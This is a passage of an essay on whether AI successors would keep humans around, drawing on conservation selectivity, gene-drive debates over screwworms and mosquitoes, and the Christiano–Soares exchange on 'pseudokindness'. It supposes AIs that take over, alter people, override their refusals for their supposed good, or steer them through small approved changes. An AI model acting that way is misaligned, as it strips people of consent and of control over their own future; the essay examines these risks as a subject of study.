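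Evidence on whether an animal's appearance affects donations is mixed. According to *A scoping review into the impact of animal imagery on pro-environmental outcomes*, people in online experiments gave more to campaigns featuring appealing animals, such as polar bears, than to those featuring stoneflies. But an analysis of a large real fundraising campaign found that a species' appeal made no difference to donations. *Mammalian Collection on Noah's Ark* cites a survey in which people offered less to conserve both otters and water voles than otters alone. People who valued the existence of both animals should have offered at least as much for the two together, though the longer description may have put some people off.

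People who live with dangerous animals also favor some species for their beauty. *Influence of Aesthetic Appreciation of Wildlife Species on Attitudes towards Their Conservation* reports interviews with Kenyan farmers and herders, most of whom named at least one species they would rescue if God gave them the power. Gazelles and giraffes came first, and people cited their beauty. "I hate the lion, but I'd rescue it because I like to watch it," one elder said. When asked which animals they wanted removed from the area, 43% named elephants and 34% named lions, usually because of the danger or damage they caused.

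Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore largely right that human conservation is selective and follows other human values much more closely than extinction risk. It is harder to say how humans would do if AIs were selective in a similar way. People tend to favor animals that are closely related to them or look like them. If AI successors also favored whatever resembled them, humans might do better than beetles. A system that learned from human writing would share our languages and much of our knowledge, though it would resemble other AIs even more.

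Even an animal people like can become much rarer. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, after cars replaced them. Most people like horses, and the species was never in danger. The same fall in the human population would leave about 1.6 billion of today's eight billion people, and a motive only to keep the species going would still be satisfied.

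### Whether to exterminate the screwworm

Yudkowsky and Soares imagined altering parasites, but some people now seriously propose exterminating one. The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its larvae burrow into the living flesh. Radiolab's *Return of the Flesh-Eaters* (2026) tells how the American entomologist Edward Knipling found a way to fight it. Female screwworms mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. From the 1950s, factories bred millions of flies, sterilized them with radiation and released them from airplanes. By 2006 the screwworm was gone from all of North and Central America, and a continuous supply of sterile flies kept it from returning through Panama.

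That barrier began to fail in 2023. Potter (2026), in *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm*, reports that a calf in Texas had screwworms on June 3, 2026, and that dozens more cases followed in Texas and New Mexico.

A *gene drive* could go further than releasing sterile flies. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, so a harmful gene tends to die out. A gene drive copies itself, so nearly all offspring inherit it. If 1% of flies carry the drive, mating is random and the drive does no harm at first, about 2% (1 − 0.99²) of the next generation carry it. The share reaches about 47% after six generations and 99% after nine. If the drive also makes females infertile when they inherit it from both parents, the population collapses once most flies carry it. In practice, the population may evolve resistance.

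Colossal Biosciences, a company better known for trying to recreate extinct animals, has proposed using a gene drive to eliminate the screwworm in the United States. According to Freethink's *CRISPR could eradicate horrific parasite that's killing cattle*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt is working on one with officials in Uruguay, where screwworms cost about 0.1% of national output.

A group of bioethicists, ecologists and other researchers led by Gregory Kaebnick concluded in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (*Science*, 2025) that deliberate extinction "might occasionally be acceptable, but only extremely rarely". Texas A&M University's *Study finds ethical justification to eradicate certain harmful species* (2025) lists their conditions. Among other things, the species must cause extreme suffering that people can't prevent in another way, it must not be ecologically vital, and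 the harm must outweigh the species' intrinsic value.

Four members of the group described its disagreements in The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*. Most members supported efforts to make the screwworm extinct, mainly because of the suffering of farm animals, and they thought economic losses alone would not justify it. But the group did not endorse eliminating *Anopheles gambiae*, the main group of mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa, although malaria causes far more human suffering. They reasoned that people could attack *Plasmodium*, the single-celled parasite that causes malaria, instead of the mosquito.

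*Is mosquito extinction morally wrong?* (Andrade, 2026) sets out the case for eliminating the mosquito. Malaria kills over 600,000 people a year, most of them young children, and mosquitoes are becoming resistant to the insecticides in bed nets. There is no evidence that losing this mosquito would cause ecological collapse. In the Independent on Saturday's *We finally may be able to rid the world of mosquitoes* (2025), Krystal Birungi, an entomologist with the research project Target Malaria in Uganda, says that her audiences are not difficult, because they live "in an area where children are dying".

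In *Mosquitoes, Screwworms, and Revisiting the Problem of Control*, the bioethicist Richard Gibson (2026) tentatively takes the other side. He accepts that the screwworm may be the best candidate for deliberate extinction, since it causes great suffering and has no obvious ecological role, but he still hesitates, for reasons he says he can't quite articulate. He worries that people have often been overconfident about managing nature and might become comfortable deciding which species deserve to exist.

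This debate supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect, because hardly anyone in it thinks that every species should survive no matter what harm it does. Even the plan to spare the mosquito involves attacking *Plasmodium*, and the Hastings Center essay doesn't address whether that parasite also has a claim to exist. But the debate also shows that many people give a species some weight even when none of their other values favor it. Nobody finds the screwworm cute, and its defenders have nothing to gain from it. Some scientists even work on protecting parasites, although *Conservation of parasites* says that threatened species lists include very few of them. People therefore seem to have a real but weak preference for the existence of species as such, and they usually override it when a species does great harm.

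This would be a mixed blessing for humans, because an AI that shared these views might not see us the way we see pandas. Humans kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, often after miserable lives, and have driven many species extinct. An AI that cared about animals could decide that we meet several of the conditions in the *Science* paper. It probably wouldn't exterminate us, because it could prevent the harm in other ways, such as closing the farms or removing our taste for meat.

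Researchers in Tanzania are already trying something like this with a project to modify mosquitoes so that they can no longer carry the malaria parasite (allAfrica, *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria*, 2026). The mosquitoes would survive without the trait that people most object to. Most people would call that a humane solution. Whether they would accept similar treatment from an AI would presumably depend on what the AI changed.

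### Pseudokindness

The motive Paul Christiano describes should protect people better than the conservation ethic, because it concerns what existing individuals want. In a 2023 exchange with Christiano, Nate Soares agreed that humans might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations, so he called what Christiano had defined *pseudokindness*.

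Soares objected that an AI could satisfy people's preferences in many ways, most of which would turn out badly. It might grant everyone wishes, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It might go by what people say they want, what their behavior suggests they want, or what they would want after years of thought, and these can be very different. A baby is a particularly hard case, since it has preferences but no opinion about whether it should grow up. Soares thought the safest standard was roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and he doubted that an AI would happen to care about that standard.

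Christiano replied that helpers don't need such an elaborate standard to avoid doing something terrible, as long as they try something else when their help is unwelcome. He imagined a weaker species, able to communicate clearly, wondering what humans will do when humans arrive. One member predicts that humans will let them get on with their lives, since humans care a little and gain nothing by killing them. Another predicts that humans will remake their society so drastically that they might as well be dead. Christiano found the first prediction much more plausible, because people who try to respect someone's wishes usually respect their independence too.

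Soares answered that he was less worried about help that people openly rejected than about creatures whose preferences weren't very consistent. They would approve each change as it came and end up in a state they would have refused at the start. He compared this to letting teenagers commit themselves permanently to whatever philosophy they held at the time.

Suppose each change leaves 98% of what a person values intact. After 50 changes, about 36% of the original remains (0.98⁵⁰), although no single change was large. But people already change a great deal over a lifetime, and societies change even more over centuries, usually without anyone approving the result in advance. Few adults wish they still had the values they held at five. Gradual change alone therefore does not show that something has gone wrong. Such change is more worrying if a much cleverer agent chooses which changes to offer,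 since it could steer people toward whatever it preferred while asking their permission every time.

Soares conceded that if preferences about existing creatures commonly result from whatever process gives minds their goals, an AI might keep people alive but alter them. Christiano thought this left open how badly the AI would treat people, but he still thought a slightly kind AI would mostly leave them to run their own lives.

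### Being able to refuse

Endangered animals can't tell conservationists what they want, except by struggling or running away, and conservationists often ignore that resistance. In the 1980s biologists captured all the remaining wild California condors to breed them in captivity, and the plan saved the species. An AI that treated humans this way could do something similar, without our consent, to save humanity from a danger that only it had noticed.

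Humans could object to a plan, explain what was wrong with it, and suggest a better one. This favors Christiano, because the worst outcomes Soares describes are easier to avoid when the people affected can say no. It also makes human conservation a poor guide to how a kind AI would behave, since much of the harm conservationists do to individual animals comes from not knowing what they want or assuming they want nothing complicated.

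How humans have treated one another is more relevant and gives each side some support. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, have driven off visitors with arrows. The Indian government could easily overpower them, but it forbids outsiders to land and leaves the islanders alone. But the governments of the United States and Canada took many thousands of Indigenous children from their families and sent them to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. Many officials and teachers believed they were helping. Parents objected, and some hid their children, but the schools continued for generations.

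The parents' objections failed although everyone involved was human and could find a common language. The officials thought they knew better than the parents what was good for the children, and an AI successor would have far stronger grounds for thinking it knew better than humans what was good for them. So the ability to refuse protects people only if the AI cares about the refusal itself, and not only as evidence about their welfare. Caring about refusal in this way is close to what Christiano means by kindness, but the conservation ethic doesn't require it.

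Even an AI that always accepted a refusal could lead people through Soares's series of small changes, because they would never refuse one. It could avoid this by telling them, before the first change, where the whole series was likely to end and asking whether they wanted that. But it would have to want their answer, and an AI that only needed permission for the next step would have no reason to ask.
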